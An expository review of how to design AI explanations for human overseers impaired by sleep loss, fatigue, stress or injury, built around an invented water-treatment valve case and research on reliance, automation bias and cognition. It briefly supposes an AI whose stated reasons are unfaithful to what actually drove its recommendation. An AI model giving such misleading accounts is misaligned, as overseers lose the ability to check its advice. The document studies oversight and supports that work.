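# Designing AI explanations for overseers who are fatigued, injured or acutely stressed

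## What an overseer does with an AI explanation

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, a person called the overseer watches what an AI system proposes or does and can approve, correct, reject or stop it. Radiologists do this when they review the output of software that flags bleeding on brain scans, and programmers do it when they allow or refuse the commands that a coding agent wants to run. To help overseers catch mistakes, designers often have the system display reasons, evidence, a confidence figure or other options along with its recommendation. This additional material is called an explanation.

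Researchers have mostly tested explanations on people who were rested and under no threat. Many overseers work while impaired, meaning that fatigue, acute stress or injury has reduced their capacity for the task below normal. Few experiments have directly tested explanations on impaired overseers, so most conclusions about them are inferences from related tasks.

### The valve case

In an invented example, a night operator at a water treatment works has been awake for 20 hours. At 3:40 a.m., a control-room screen shows that the AI system managing the filters needs approval to close the outlet valve on filter 4, because a sensor there indicates that the filtered water has turned cloudy. The operator has ten minutes to answer. If the water is cloudy and the valve stays open, badly filtered water runs into the tank that supplies the town. If the sensor is wrong and the valve closes, the works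 loses a quarter of its output and the tank may run low before the morning peak. A 2:05 a.m. entry in the maintenance log shows that a technician cleaned the sensor, and cleaning can leave air bubbles that register as cloudiness. A hand-held meter hangs beside the sampling tap, two minutes' walk away.

The operator has to notice the request, understand it, verify it, decide, and act before the ten minutes run out. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a similar loop in which overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and the intervention changes what they then have to monitor. The five-step version makes verification a separate step because that is where explanations differ most in usefulness.

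An explanation helps least with noticing a request, because the operator can't read it before looking at the screen. A sound or a flashing border has to draw their attention. Wording can still help the operator sort requests. "Cloudy water entering town supply" stands out from a dozen routine requests, while "valve 4: change requested" does not. Understanding is easier to support, because a couple of plain sentences can cover what the operator needs to know: which valve this is, what closing it does to the town's supply, and how long reopening takes.

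Verifying advice means checking it against evidence that does not come from the advice itself. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it makes this check possible. Their clearest example is a maze. If an AI system answers only that a way through exists, a person must either trust it or solve the maze alone. If the system also draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds and spot any place where it crosses a wall. A bad path does not prove that no good one exists, so this check can confirm the system's answer but cannot disprove it. They add that most tasks do not allow such a quick check. The valve request more or less does, because the water is within reach. "Confirm with the hand-held meter at tap 4; sensor last serviced 2:05 a.m." gives the operator something to check, while three paragraphs on why high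 readings indicate cloudy water would not.

People can mistake more output from the same system for a check. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with AI advice that was right on exactly 75% of the cars. Some participants also saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical specifications. The experimenters had picked the cars so that the advice was equally likely to be right whether or not those verdicts agreed. People who saw the separate verdicts accepted right advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%), and the display changed behaviour only where the verdicts agreed. The experimenters ran the study online, with a median session of 17 minutes, and did not try to tire or frighten anyone, so applying the result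 to the valve operator is an inference. But the operator could make the same mistake if the waterworks screen lists two assessments based on the same bubbly sensor.

To decide, the operator has to weigh a contaminated tank against an empty one. An explanation can set out both outcomes and any options between them, such as halving the flow while someone takes a sample. The operator also has to act in time, and reading each sentence on the screen uses up some of the ten minutes. At this point, an explanation can usefully state the deadline and what happens to the valve if nobody answers. It cannot supply authority or a working control. Gaube and colleagues count both the overseer's permission to act and the availability of the action among the preconditions for intervening at all.

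### Kinds of explanation

Five kinds cover most of what overseers see. With each comes one line from the valve case.

- Stated reasons are sentences that give grounds for the advice: "Filter 4 is passing cloudy water, so its outlet should close."
- Highlighted inputs mark the data that weighed most in the model's output: the screen shows the sensor trace from 3:10 to 3:35 in orange.
- Similar cases are past episodes that resemble the present one: "Same pattern on 14 March; inspection found a damaged filter bed."
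- Confidence is the system's estimate of the chance that it is right: "87% likely that the water is cloudy."
- Alternatives are other actions, or changes in the facts that would have changed the advice (researchers call the latter counterfactuals): "With a reading below 0.5, the valve would stay open."

An explanation is a separate output from the recommendation, and it may not match how the system reached that recommendation. One way to find the inputs to highlight is to delete or mask parts of the input one at a time and measure how much the output changes. Stated reasons are usually free text from a language model. A related form is chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three qualities that people often confuse: plausibility (it makes sense to a reader),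 faithfulness (it reflects how the model reached its output) and utility (it helps the reader do something). An explanation can be readable and persuasive without being faithful. For example, the waterworks system might cite the cloudiness reading when its recommendation depended mostly on the time of night.

Sun treats faithfulness as essential, while Fok and Weld call it largely irrelevant to a single decision. Both are probably right, but about different overseers. An operator with a meter can check whether the water is cloudy, regardless of how the model reached its answer. An engineer who has to decide next week whether the system will work with a new filter needs to know what the model was responding to.

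The kinds of explanation also affect people differently, but the differences don't yield a ranking. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people approved or refused eight loan applications, with different explanations or none. High displayed confidence made people follow the AI model more and lowered their mental load. Highlighted inputs did not improve accuracy over the other conditions. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand, but these raised overall accuracy, and when the model was right they also raised reliance and reduced mental load. The confidence finding is the most worrying for tired operators, because a high number encourages agreement whether or not the confidence is justified. This is also an inference, because the study did not test tired people.

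### Relying on advice and checking it

Over-reliance is accepting automated advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured these behaviours, 20 of them with novice participants. It defines appropriate reliance as telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference, so how often someone agrees with the system is a poor measure of it.

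Suppose the valve operator answers 200 requests in a month, and the system is right in 190 of them. All the counts are invented.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 185 | 9 |
| Rejected | 5 | 1 |

The operator accepted 194 of 200 requests, or 97%, but this rate doesn't show how well the operator told right requests from wrong ones. A colleague on another shift, facing the same mix, also accepted 97%, made up of all 190 right requests and only 4 of the 10 wrong ones. The colleague caught six errors, and the first operator caught one. Approving every request unread would have given 190 good outcomes, more than the first operator's 186 in the table.

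*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a person who agrees with the system may have reached the same answer alone. Some researchers therefore record people's answers before the advice appears and count how often they switch. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also separates the probability that a person follows advice from the person's ability to tell one case from another. Its benchmark is a perfectly rational decision-maker on the same task.

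The used-car experiment shows why the separation matters. Mishra and colleagues also gave half the participants written explanations. With explanations, acceptance of right advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6%, while rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. People agreed with the advice more often, and since it was right three times out of four, they made more correct decisions overall. There is no sign that they had become better at spotting errors.

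*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, reports a figure that matches the invented one. Users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of approval prompts, which let them allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic reads this as a hint that many people click through by reflex, but the rate alone cannot establish that, since most of the commands were probably safe. A second study is much better evidence. It replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The exact figure may not carry over to ordinary users, because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic released the numbers to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Still, planting an error measures how often people catch one, which an acceptance rate does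 not.

Automation bias is using automated advice as a substitute for looking at the evidence oneself, while complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes call for. Both can lead to commission errors and omission errors. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the operator closes the valve because of the bubbles. An omission error is failing to act because the automated system gave no warning, as when filter 2 starts leaking, no request appears, and nobody looks at it. Explanations are little use against omission errors, because there is no advice to explain.

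In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated complacency and bias as overlapping problems of attention. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, summarise their account as saying that people with several things to do shift their attention from the automated task to the manual ones. This can be sensible when the system is reliable, but it still delays or prevents the discovery of a fault. In one experiment that Merritt and colleagues describe, operators who were juggling tasks grew most complacent when the automation had been highly and constantly reliable, while reliability made no difference to operators with a single task. Eye-tracking studies found that people who missed automation failures had looked less at the automated display. Moving that display to the centre of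 the screen did not solve the problem.

Researchers disagree about whether complacency requires an error. Some infer it only after an error has slipped through, which Merritt and colleagues find somewhat circular. The alternative is to compare how often a person checks with how often they ought to. By that standard, an operator who approves forty requests without opening the log has been complacent if a mistake could reach the town's water, even if all forty requests were sound. Hardly ever checking is fine by the same standard if the system is reliable enough and the stakes are low enough.

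### Functional state

Functional state is a person's current capacity to do a task. It can change within a shift, whereas training and knowledge change over months. An operator who would open the log at noon may not think of it at 3:40 a.m.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. They define self-control as the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, and give severe sleep deprivation as one example of losing it. They list understandable systems, which oversight rules also call for, as an aid to knowledge. On their account, exhaustion can weaken both knowledge and self-control, so an exhausted operator could have an excellent explanation and a working valve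 control and still fail. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiment on tired overseers. Impairment may also change how much people check, which experiments would need to test.

Several conditions can lower functional state, and people often don't distinguish them in everyday speech. Fatigue from lack of sleep depends on how long someone has been awake and how well they slept before. The valve operator has it after 20 hours awake, even if the night was quiet. Fatigue from long work on one task can build up in someone who slept well but has watched filter readings for four hours without a break. A person can have both. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses "approval fatigue" for a third condition, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This could be habit as much as tiredness. In the planted-command study, testers refused about 17%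 of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but those figures alone can't separate the effects of habit and tiredness.

Acute stress is a short-lived response of body and mind to a threat or demand, such as a chlorine alarm sounding in the next room. Chronic stress lasts for weeks or months. Time pressure is a feature of the situation, such as a ten-minute deadline. It often causes stress, but either can occur without the other. Sterz and colleagues likewise classify exhaustion as a characteristic of the person and time pressure as a circumstance. The distinction matters in practice because extending the deadline to an hour would remove the time pressure but not the operator's lack of sleep.

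Injury is physical damage, with or without pain. An operator who slipped on the filter gantry and hit their head could be rested, unhurried and calm when the request came up, and still be impaired as an overseer.

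## How sleep loss and long duty affect judgement

Someone who has missed a night's sleep can often still solve a logic puzzle, but has far more trouble watching a screen on which almost nothing happens. Overseers do plenty of such watching. They also have to change their minds when new evidence comes in, and sleep loss seems to make that harder too. Most of this comes from studies that used reaction tests, memory lists and card games rather than AI explanations, so applying the results to overseers is an inference throughout this section.

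### Which abilities fail first

The most useful comparison is *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010), which combined the results of 70 articles on 1,533 healthy adults who had gone without sleep for up to 48 hours. It gives each effect in standard deviations, which measure how much scores ordinarily vary. Negative numbers mean worse performance after sleep loss.

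| Ability | What a typical test asks for | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attention | Press a button whenever a signal appears | −0.762 (lapses) | −0.732 |
| Working memory | Hold a few items in mind and use them | −0.555 | −0.515 |
| Complex attention | Respond to some signals and ignore others | −0.479 | −0.312 |
| Short-term memory | Recall a list of words | −0.383 | not measured |
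| Processing speed | Repeat a simple, practised operation quickly | −0.245 (not significant) | −0.302 |
| Reasoning | Solve a logic problem | −0.125 (not significant) | not measured |

A lapse is a missed or badly delayed response, usually one slower than half a second. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.762 means that about 78% of rested people outperform the average sleep-deprived person. For reasoning, the figure is about 55%, close to the 50% that would mean no effect. Lim and Dinges think a decline in sustained attention is the hardest for people to compensate for.

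The reasoning result is weaker than it looks. It rests on 12 measurements, which Lim and Dinges warn may be too few to detect a real effect. The results also vary widely. One experiment found slightly better reasoning after sleep loss, while two found drops of more than a full standard deviation. The category includes vocabulary questions, which draw on what people already know. Lim and Dinges left out experiments on decision-making because the tasks were too different to combine. A more recent review, *The impact of sleep loss on decision making*, cautions that overall scores can hide changes in how people reach their answers. So it is safer to conclude only that people can usually still do short, self-contained puzzles after a night awake, not that their reasoning is intact.

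Overseers are more likely to have had too little sleep than none at all. *Impact of one night of sleep restriction on sleepiness and cognitive function* (2024) combines 44 studies in which people had between two and six hours to sleep on a single night. Lapses in attention rose by 0.489 standard deviations and reaction times by 0.512. The analysis found no significant effect on working memory, choosing between responses, or holding back a response. Attention is again the ability most clearly affected, and after one short night it may be the only one in which tests of this kind can detect a decline.

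The ability to hold back a response matters for overseers because approving requests can become a habit. *A meta-analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation on inhibitory control* (Choong, Byrne and colleagues, 2024) combined 24 studies with a total of 712 healthy adults and examined two tasks. In the first, people press a button for every letter except X. In the second, they try to cancel a response they have already begun when they get a signal. Sleep loss worsened performance by 0.475 standard deviations on the first task and 0.482 on the second, although the second estimate is based on only eight results and shrinks to 0.355 after a correction for studies that may have gone unpublished. These findings differ from those of the analysis of single short nights, probably because Choong and colleagues included people who had not slept at all.

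An operator who has approved forty routine valve requests, and whose forty-first is a mistake, is in a loosely similar position to someone doing the laboratory tasks. The tasks measure split-second responses and the operator has ten minutes, but the extra time doesn't help an operator who presses "approve" before reading the request.

### When the situation changes

Suppose the operator decides at 3:41 a.m. that the water from filter 4 is cloudy. At 3:44 the hand-held meter shows that it is clear. The operator now has to abandon the first judgement and act on the meter reading.

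*Feedback Blunting* (2015), a Washington State University study published in *Sleep*, examined a simple version of this problem in 26 adults aged 22 to 40, who spent six days and nights in a controlled laboratory. The experimenters randomly assigned 13 of them to stay awake for 62 hours and let the other 13 sleep. Everyone did a decision task at the start, after the sleep-deprived group's two nights awake, and after two nights of recovery sleep. They had to learn from feedback which items to respond to and which to leave alone. Then, without warning, the experimenters reversed the rule, so people had to respond to the items they had learned to leave alone.

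The sleep-deprived group had difficulty learning the original rule and, unlike the rested group, showed a "profound impairment" in adapting to the reversal. Their skin conductance, which rises with sweating and roughly indicates emotional response, also changed less after feedback, so being told they were wrong seemed to matter less to them.

Poor attention does not seem to explain the failure. The sleep-deprived participants had lapses, but these could not account for their trouble with the reversal, and their performance on a working memory test did not change significantly. Well-rested people do not show the same pattern when parts of a similar task are hidden from them to mimic what a drowsy person might miss. The Washington State team suggests that an error may register without having its usual effect, either because it carries less emotional weight or because the person does not connect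 it with the choice that caused it.

The second possibility is the central idea of *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss*, which compares sleep-deprived people with amnesia patients. Both groups do fairly well at logical reasoning but have difficulty using the outcome of one choice to guide the next. In the Iowa Gambling Task, for example, players draw cards from several decks and must learn from their wins and losses which decks are worth choosing. Sleep-deprived players are slower to move to the good decks, even though no single draw requires much reasoning.

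Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to reduced attention. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* raises the possibility that loss of attention explains some of the effect of sleep loss on risky choices. But the same study found problems with negative feedback after only eight hours of deprivation, while the decline in attention was consistent at 15 to 20 hours, so the feedback problems appeared before the loss of attention that might have caused them. If this timing holds up, people could become worse at learning from mistakes before they become noticeably worse at watching a screen, though one study is not enough to overturn the usual view that attention declines first.

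Extrapolating from 62 hours to the valve operator's 20 is a large step. In one experiment, 11 people kept awake for 38 hours also adapted less well than rested people when the rule reversed. But when French emergency doctors sorted cards by a rule that changed without notice, those who had worked 14 or 24 hours through the night did about as well as colleagues who had rested at home, though they did worse on tests of working memory and processing speed. With only 40 doctors, the study could have missed a modest effect, but the result is a reason not to assume that every tired overseer clings to a first impression.

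Repeated short nights may have a different effect. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* found that people on restricted sleep tended to pursue whatever had just been rewarded and put less effort into combining feedback over several rounds. Banks and Dinges's review, *Behavioral and Physiological Consequences of Sleep Restriction*, also lists perseveration, which means persisting with a thought after it has stopped being useful.

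The danger is that an overseer reads correct new information but doesn't change the decision. The operator might see the clear sample, write down the reading and close the valve anyway. If the screen only replaces one sensor value with another, the operator has to work out that the earlier conclusion is wrong. Displaying the consequence in words would probably be safer: "The water at tap 4 is clear. The reason for closing valve 4 no longer holds." These experiments did not test such a message, and it only helps when the system has the new evidence. If only the operator has the meter reading, the screen will keep recommending closure.

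The trouble with initial learning also matters because overseers gradually find out which kinds of advice a system gets wrong, for instance that its cloudiness warnings are unreliable after a sensor cleaning. Someone who learns slowly from outcomes may need to see more bad warnings before noticing the connection. A rested colleague who has already noticed it could put it in the shift notes, so the night operator does not have to discover it alone.

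### Feeling sleepy and being impaired

The best-known experiment on short sleep suggests that people often don't know how impaired they are, so simply asking overseers whether they are fit to work may not be a reliable safeguard.

*Sleep debt* (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, 2003) describes an experiment in which healthy volunteers lived in a laboratory for 20 days. After three nights with eight hours in bed, the volunteers spent 14 nights on fixed schedules. Thirteen people had four hours in bed each night, 13 had six, and nine had eight. Every two hours while awake, they took a set of tests, including the ten-minute psychomotor vigilance test, in which a person watches for a signal and presses a button as soon as it appears.

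Lapses increased over the 14 days, most in the four-hour group, less in the six-hour group, and only marginally among people with eight hours in bed. There was no sign that anyone's performance adapted to the shorter nights. In *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, the company soon.works interprets the results to mean that the six-hour group ended with about as many lapses as people have after one night without sleep, and the four-hour group with about as many as after two. Lapses also increased in an independent experiment, reported in *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), rising steadily over seven days among 18 people with three hours in bed each night.

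The volunteers seemed largely unaware that their performance kept getting worse. They reported feeling sleepier soon after the short nights began, but their sleepiness ratings rose only slightly after that. The four-hour group had more lapses than the six-hour group, yet its ratings were not reliably higher.

Any rule that relies on overseers to declare themselves unfit has a serious weakness, because sleep-deprived people can misjudge their own impairment. After ten nights of six hours' sleep, an operator may feel much as they did after three, and reasonably conclude that they have got used to it. Even an honest and conscientious operator would then wrongly report being fit. They also have few chances to discover the error, because a lapse during quiet monitoring usually has no visible result.

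Self-reports are more informative after a single bad night. In *Impact of one night of sleep restriction on sleepiness and cognitive function*, felt sleepiness rose by 0.986 standard deviations, about twice the increase in lapses. However, how sleepy people felt was not significantly related to how little they had slept. A sensible policy would therefore act on reports of unfitness but not treat their absence as evidence of fitness. This also supports limiting working hours or using devices that estimate alertness, since neither depends on how the person feels. But devices can also miss the problem. Van Dongen and colleagues recorded a slow brain wave that researchers use as an objective marker of sleepiness, and it did not distinguish the four-hour group from the others even while the groups' lapses were diverging.

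Counting hours awake gives a rough alternative. Across the short-sleep groups and another group that stayed awake for three nights, lapses rose almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. After 20 hours awake, the valve operator is a little over four hours past that point. Someone who sleeps six hours a night is awake for 18, which exceeds it by about two hours a day, and reaches about the same total after two days. These figures describe an average person, but Van Dongen and colleagues also found that people differ in how badly sleep loss affects them, regardless of how much sleep they need.

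### Time awake, time of day and time on task

The valve operator has been awake for 20 hours, and it is 3:40 in the morning. Suppose they have also been watching the filters since midnight without a break. Any of these could reduce their attention, and each has a different remedy: sleep, a different shift pattern and a rest from the screen, respectively.

The effects of time awake and time of day are hard to separate, because people who stay up late have been awake longer and are also up when the body is preparing for sleep. One way to separate them is to keep people awake for several days and test them around the clock. Van Dongen and Dinges (2005) present results from 13 people kept awake for 88 hours and tested every two hours. Night recurs while the hours awake keep adding up, so the body's daily rhythm can show as a rise and fall on top of a longer decline. Lim and Dinges report that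 the vigilance test is sensitive to both time awake and time of day.

Their own meta-analysis nevertheless found that only time awake predicted which studies had larger drops in accuracy. Time of day did not, which surprised them. They suspect that differences between the tests obscured its effect, and they note that people's internal clocks vary considerably. *Quantifying Cognitive Impairment After Sleep Deprivation at Different Times of Day* also found no effect of time of day on lapses after a sleepless night, but its tests took place at 8:00 a.m., 12:30 p.m. and 4:30 p.m., so its results have little bearing on someone deciding about a valve before dawn.

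The longer people watch for something rare, the more slowly and less reliably they detect it. Psychologists call this effect of time on task the vigilance decrement. A busy task keeps drawing a person's attention back, but someone watching a quiet screen has nothing to respond to and must keep themselves alert, which becomes harder as the watch goes on.

Sleep loss makes this decline steeper. Lim and Dinges cite evidence of this after total sleep deprivation, and *Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue* reports a similar interaction among people who built up a moderate sleep debt over a working week. As the week went on, their attention failed more readily during prolonged mental work, but their ability to hold back a response was largely unaffected. So a four-hour watch may be riskier on Friday than on Monday, even if the operator slept equally long the night before.

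In AI oversight, this matters most for omission errors such as the unreported leak at filter 2, because someone must still be looking carefully at an uneventful screen after several hours to spot the leak. Shorter watches or another task between watches might help.

### Familiar tasks, engaging tasks and reading an explanation

Fatigue impairs performance on some tasks more than others, and the exceptions could be useful to designers. Lim and Dinges describe a theory by Pilcher and colleagues that performance drops most on monotonous tasks because people must supply their own concentration, while an interesting task partly holds their attention. This would help explain why a sleepless night sometimes impairs performance on demanding logic tests less than on pressing a button at a signal. Practice may also protect people. In tests of processing speed, people repeat simple operations such as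 matching symbols to numbers, and Lim and Dinges suggest that people still perform such overlearned skills accurately when fatigued.

Control over the pace may be another protection, because a person who can slow down may avoid mistakes. In *Meta-analysis of the relationship between total sleep deprivation and performance*, Koslowsky and Babkoff analysed 27 studies and found that sleep loss had stronger effects when the task set the pace than when the person did. They also found that speed suffered more than accuracy, but Lim and Dinges found no such difference. Lim and Dinges could not test pacing properly, since most tests of any one ability were paced the same way, and they suspect that pacing matters only in certain conditions, such as extremely long deprivation.

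Reviewing AI output can be engaging or dull, depending on the flow of requests. An operator is likely to stay attentive to a single unusual recommendation when the town's water is at stake. Reviewing forty similar requests, nearly all of them sound, is more like the monotonous tests on which sleep-deprived people do worst. The same operator may handle the first request well and the fortieth poorly, even with the same explanation on the screen.

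Experience only partly helps a tired operator. Someone who has taken hundreds of water samples can probably take another one correctly at 3:40 a.m. They have had much less practice at judging whether a newly written paragraph justifies closing a valve, because the text differs each time and the mistake in it may too. Where a fixed procedure can expose an error, a tired overseer can reasonably be expected to do better by following it than by being asked simply to assess the system's reasoning. But the procedure has to fit the error, since an operator who always rechecks the cloudiness sensor will reliably miss the bubbles.

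Explanations depend most directly on the ability to understand connected text, and the meta-analyses of sleep loss have no category for it. Lim and Dinges include a test in which 26 people recalled a prose passage after 24 hours awake, with no measurable effect. In a story-recall test of six junior doctors who had slept a little while on call, scores fell by only 0.119 standard deviations. These small experiments are mildly reassuring that tired people can take in a short passage, but someone can repeat an argument accurately without noticing that it is a bad one.

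Several of the reasoning tests come slightly closer. In Baddeley's logical reasoning test, people read a short statement about the order of two letters, such as "A does not follow B", and judge whether it matches the pair in front of them. Everything they need is in one line, whereas an explanation of the valve request may mention the sensor trace in its first sentence and a "second assessment" in its fourth. The operator has to keep both in mind to realise that they come from the same sensor. That draws on working memory, where Lim and Dinges found a much larger loss than in reasoning. A tired operator could understand every sentence and still miss that the second assessment adds nothing new.

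## How acute stress and time pressure affect judgement

Suppose the valve operator has slept well this time, but a chlorine alarm goes off in the next room at 3:38 a.m. The valve request appears two minutes later, with the usual ten minutes to answer. In laboratory experiments, acute stress alone usually modestly impairs the kinds of thinking overseers need, and the impairment may be much larger when people also run out of time. These experiments used memory tests, puzzles and button presses rather than AI explanations, so applying their results to overseers requires inference.

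### The fast response and the slow response

Within seconds of a threat, the nervous system triggers a release of adrenaline and noradrenaline, the heart speeds up and the skin begins to sweat. Over the next few minutes, the body also releases cortisol, a hormone that makes stored energy available. Heart rate and sweating return to normal within minutes of the threat ending, while cortisol stays high for another 40 to 60 minutes, according to *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, 2025).

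When the valve request appears at 3:40, the operator's heart is already pounding but their cortisol has only begun to rise. If a colleague reports at 3:45 that it was a false alarm, the operator may feel calm by 3:55 but still have raised cortisol at 4:25. Feeling calm is therefore poor evidence that the stress response is over.

The delay also affects what people remember. *Emotions in simulation-based education* describes research in which people remembered information better when they encountered it during stress or just after it began, and worse when the stress had come as little as 30 minutes earlier. Stress also made it harder to recall things they already knew. So the operator might remember the alarm, forget at 3:42 that a technician had cleaned the sensor, and retain little of an explanation they first read at 4:10. It would be safer for the explanation to mention the cleaning than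 to rely on the operator's memory.

### Working memory, flexibility and self-restraint

The broadest evidence on stress and thinking comes from *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016), a meta-analysis of 51 studies with 2,486 participants. Executive functions are the mental abilities that let people plan and act on a goal instead of out of habit. The effects below are in standard deviations, as in the sleep research, and negative numbers mean stress made performance worse.

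| Ability | What a typical test asks for | Effect of stress |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, all tests | Say whether a letter matches one heard a few letters ago | −0.197 |
| Working memory, heavy load | The same, three or more letters back | −0.303 |
| Working memory, lighter load | The same, one or two letters back | −0.049 (not significant) |
| Cognitive flexibility | Sort cards by a rule that changes | −0.300 |
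| Response inhibition | Hold back a key press at a stop signal | +0.296 |
| Cognitive inhibition | Ignore distracting information | −0.208 |

These effects are small: with an effect size of −0.197, about 58% of unstressed people would outperform the average stressed person. Shields and colleagues also scored each study on how well it excluded other influences, such as medication, smoking or a long run of earlier tests. In the best-controlled studies with a heavy memory load, they estimated a larger loss of 0.519, close to the working-memory loss after a night or two without sleep.

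Memory load may also explain some of the null results. *Physical Activity versus Psychological Stress* reports that stress raised people's cortisol without changing their working memory, either immediately or 35 minutes later. In the test, they had to look back only two letters, which Shields and colleagues would count as a lighter load. A stressed operator may cope well with comparing one reading with one limit, but would probably cope less well with comparing three readings, two timestamps and a limit mentioned four sentences earlier.

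The flexibility result is relevant to whether an overseer can drop a first judgement when the hand-held meter contradicts it. The result comes from only six studies with 280 people, and its margin of error ranges from almost no effect to a loss of more than half a standard deviation. It is consistent with the sleep experiment in which people failed to adapt to a reversed rule.

Shields and colleagues found that stress impaired working memory more when people were tested longer afterwards. They had expected it to recover with time, because people who take cortisol as a pill do worse at first and then better after about an hour. The increase in impairment may partly reflect which studies tested people late, since it faded once they accounted for study quality. But cortisol pills also did not impair executive functions overall, even though a modest dose raises cortisol several times as much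 as stress does. Cortisol therefore can't fully explain how stress affects thinking.

The two inhibition results are the least secure. In a commentary on the meta-analysis, Dang (2017) objected to how Shields and colleagues had sorted the tests. They had counted repeating a list of items in order as a test of ignoring distractions, but most researchers use it to measure memory. They had also put four studies using the "sustained attention to response task" in that category. In this task people press a key for every digit except one, which Dang considered clearly a test of holding back a response. When Dang moved those four studies to the response inhibition category, the apparent benefit of stress for response inhibition shrank from 0.296 to 0.06 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

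Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the original sorting. Mistakes on the disputed task seem to come more from wandering attention than from a failure to stop, and stress affected performance on it much as on other attention tests. But Shields agreed with Dang that the effect of stress on inhibition is still unsettled. Shields and Yonelinas (2018) welcomed a second group of critics' call for more rigour but denied that the choices in the meta-analysis had been arbitrary. For now, there is no good basis for predicting whether the chlorine alarm would make the operator more or less likely to press "approve" out of habit.

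### When stressed people run out of time

Doroc and colleagues used the knapsack problem to test whole decisions whose right answer did not depend on personal taste. A person sees several items, each with a weight and a value, and has to say whether any combination stays within a weight limit and reaches a target value. Suppose the items are 5 kg worth $4, 4 kg worth $5 and 3 kg worth $3, with a limit of 8 kg. If the target is $8, the answer is yes, because the second and third items together weigh 7 kg and are worth $8. If the target is $9, the answer is no, but being sure of that means ruling out every combination. Each puzzle in the study had eight items, which makes 256 combinations, and people had 40 seconds to solve it.

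The 42 participants, mostly university students, came in on two days. On one day they took the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard way of causing stress in the laboratory. They had five minutes to prepare a pitch for their dream job, gave it in front of two supposed experts, and then counted down from 2,047 in steps of 17. On the other day they talked about their hobbies and counted up in steps of 15 with nobody judging them. After each session they solved 72 puzzles, half easy and half hard.

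The main analysis covers the 27 people whose cortisol clearly rose after the stress test. Over both days they got 89.7% of the easy puzzles right and 69.4% of the hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. A cortisol rise one standard deviation larger went with a small drop in accuracy, of 1.7 percentage points. Among these 27 people, stress did not reduce accuracy more on hard puzzles than on easy ones, contrary to what Doroc and colleagues had expected. In the full sample, the loss was mainly on hard puzzles, but only with one of the three measures of stress.

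The difference was much bigger on puzzles where people used up all 40 seconds, about 36% of the total. On those, accuracy was 5.7 points lower on the stress day than on the calm day. On the rest, the gap was about one point and could easily have been chance. The drop was concentrated in puzzles where the right answer was "yes". When stressed people ran out of time on these, their accuracy fell by 25 points, to not much better than guessing, because they had started answering "no".

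This is the most striking result in the study and also one of the weakest. Doroc and colleagues noticed the pattern after seeing the data and had not preregistered their analysis. They also kept the time limit at 40 seconds on both days. People presumably ran out of time on the puzzles they found hard, so a timeout may be a sign of difficulty as much as a cause of error. Separating stress from time pressure would take an experiment that randomly assigns people to one of four conditions: stressed or calm, with a short or long deadline.

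A waterworks can't prevent every chlorine alarm, but it may be able to give the operator 20 minutes to respond instead of ten. If stress does most of its harm when time runs out, the extra minutes would help a stressed operator more than a calm one. They might help much less if timeouts mainly reflect how hard the task is.

It is also unclear what the extra "no" answers would mean for an overseer. Doroc and colleagues describe them as pessimism, which might lead an operator to refuse more requests. But they also suggest that people under time pressure fall back on a simple rule, such as answering no whenever they haven't found a combination that works. An operator checking a request for mistakes could similarly conclude that there are none because they haven't found any, and approve it. The two interpretations predict opposite errors, and the knapsack results are consistent with both.

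### Confidence and first answers

An overseer who is unsure can fetch the meter or call a colleague, but this helps only if they feel unsure when they are likely to be wrong. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. It differs from general overconfidence or underconfidence. Someone who reports 80% confidence on every answer and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated on average, but their confidence doesn't indicate which answers to check.

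Reyes, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out*, gave 120 Chilean students the Trier Social Stress Test and measured their cortisol responses. A year later they brought back 27 of them, nine each with high, medium and low responses. In each of 320 trials, these students saw two brief displays of striped patches, chose the one containing a patch with stronger contrast, and rated their confidence. All three groups were right about 83% of the time, with an average confidence of 84%.

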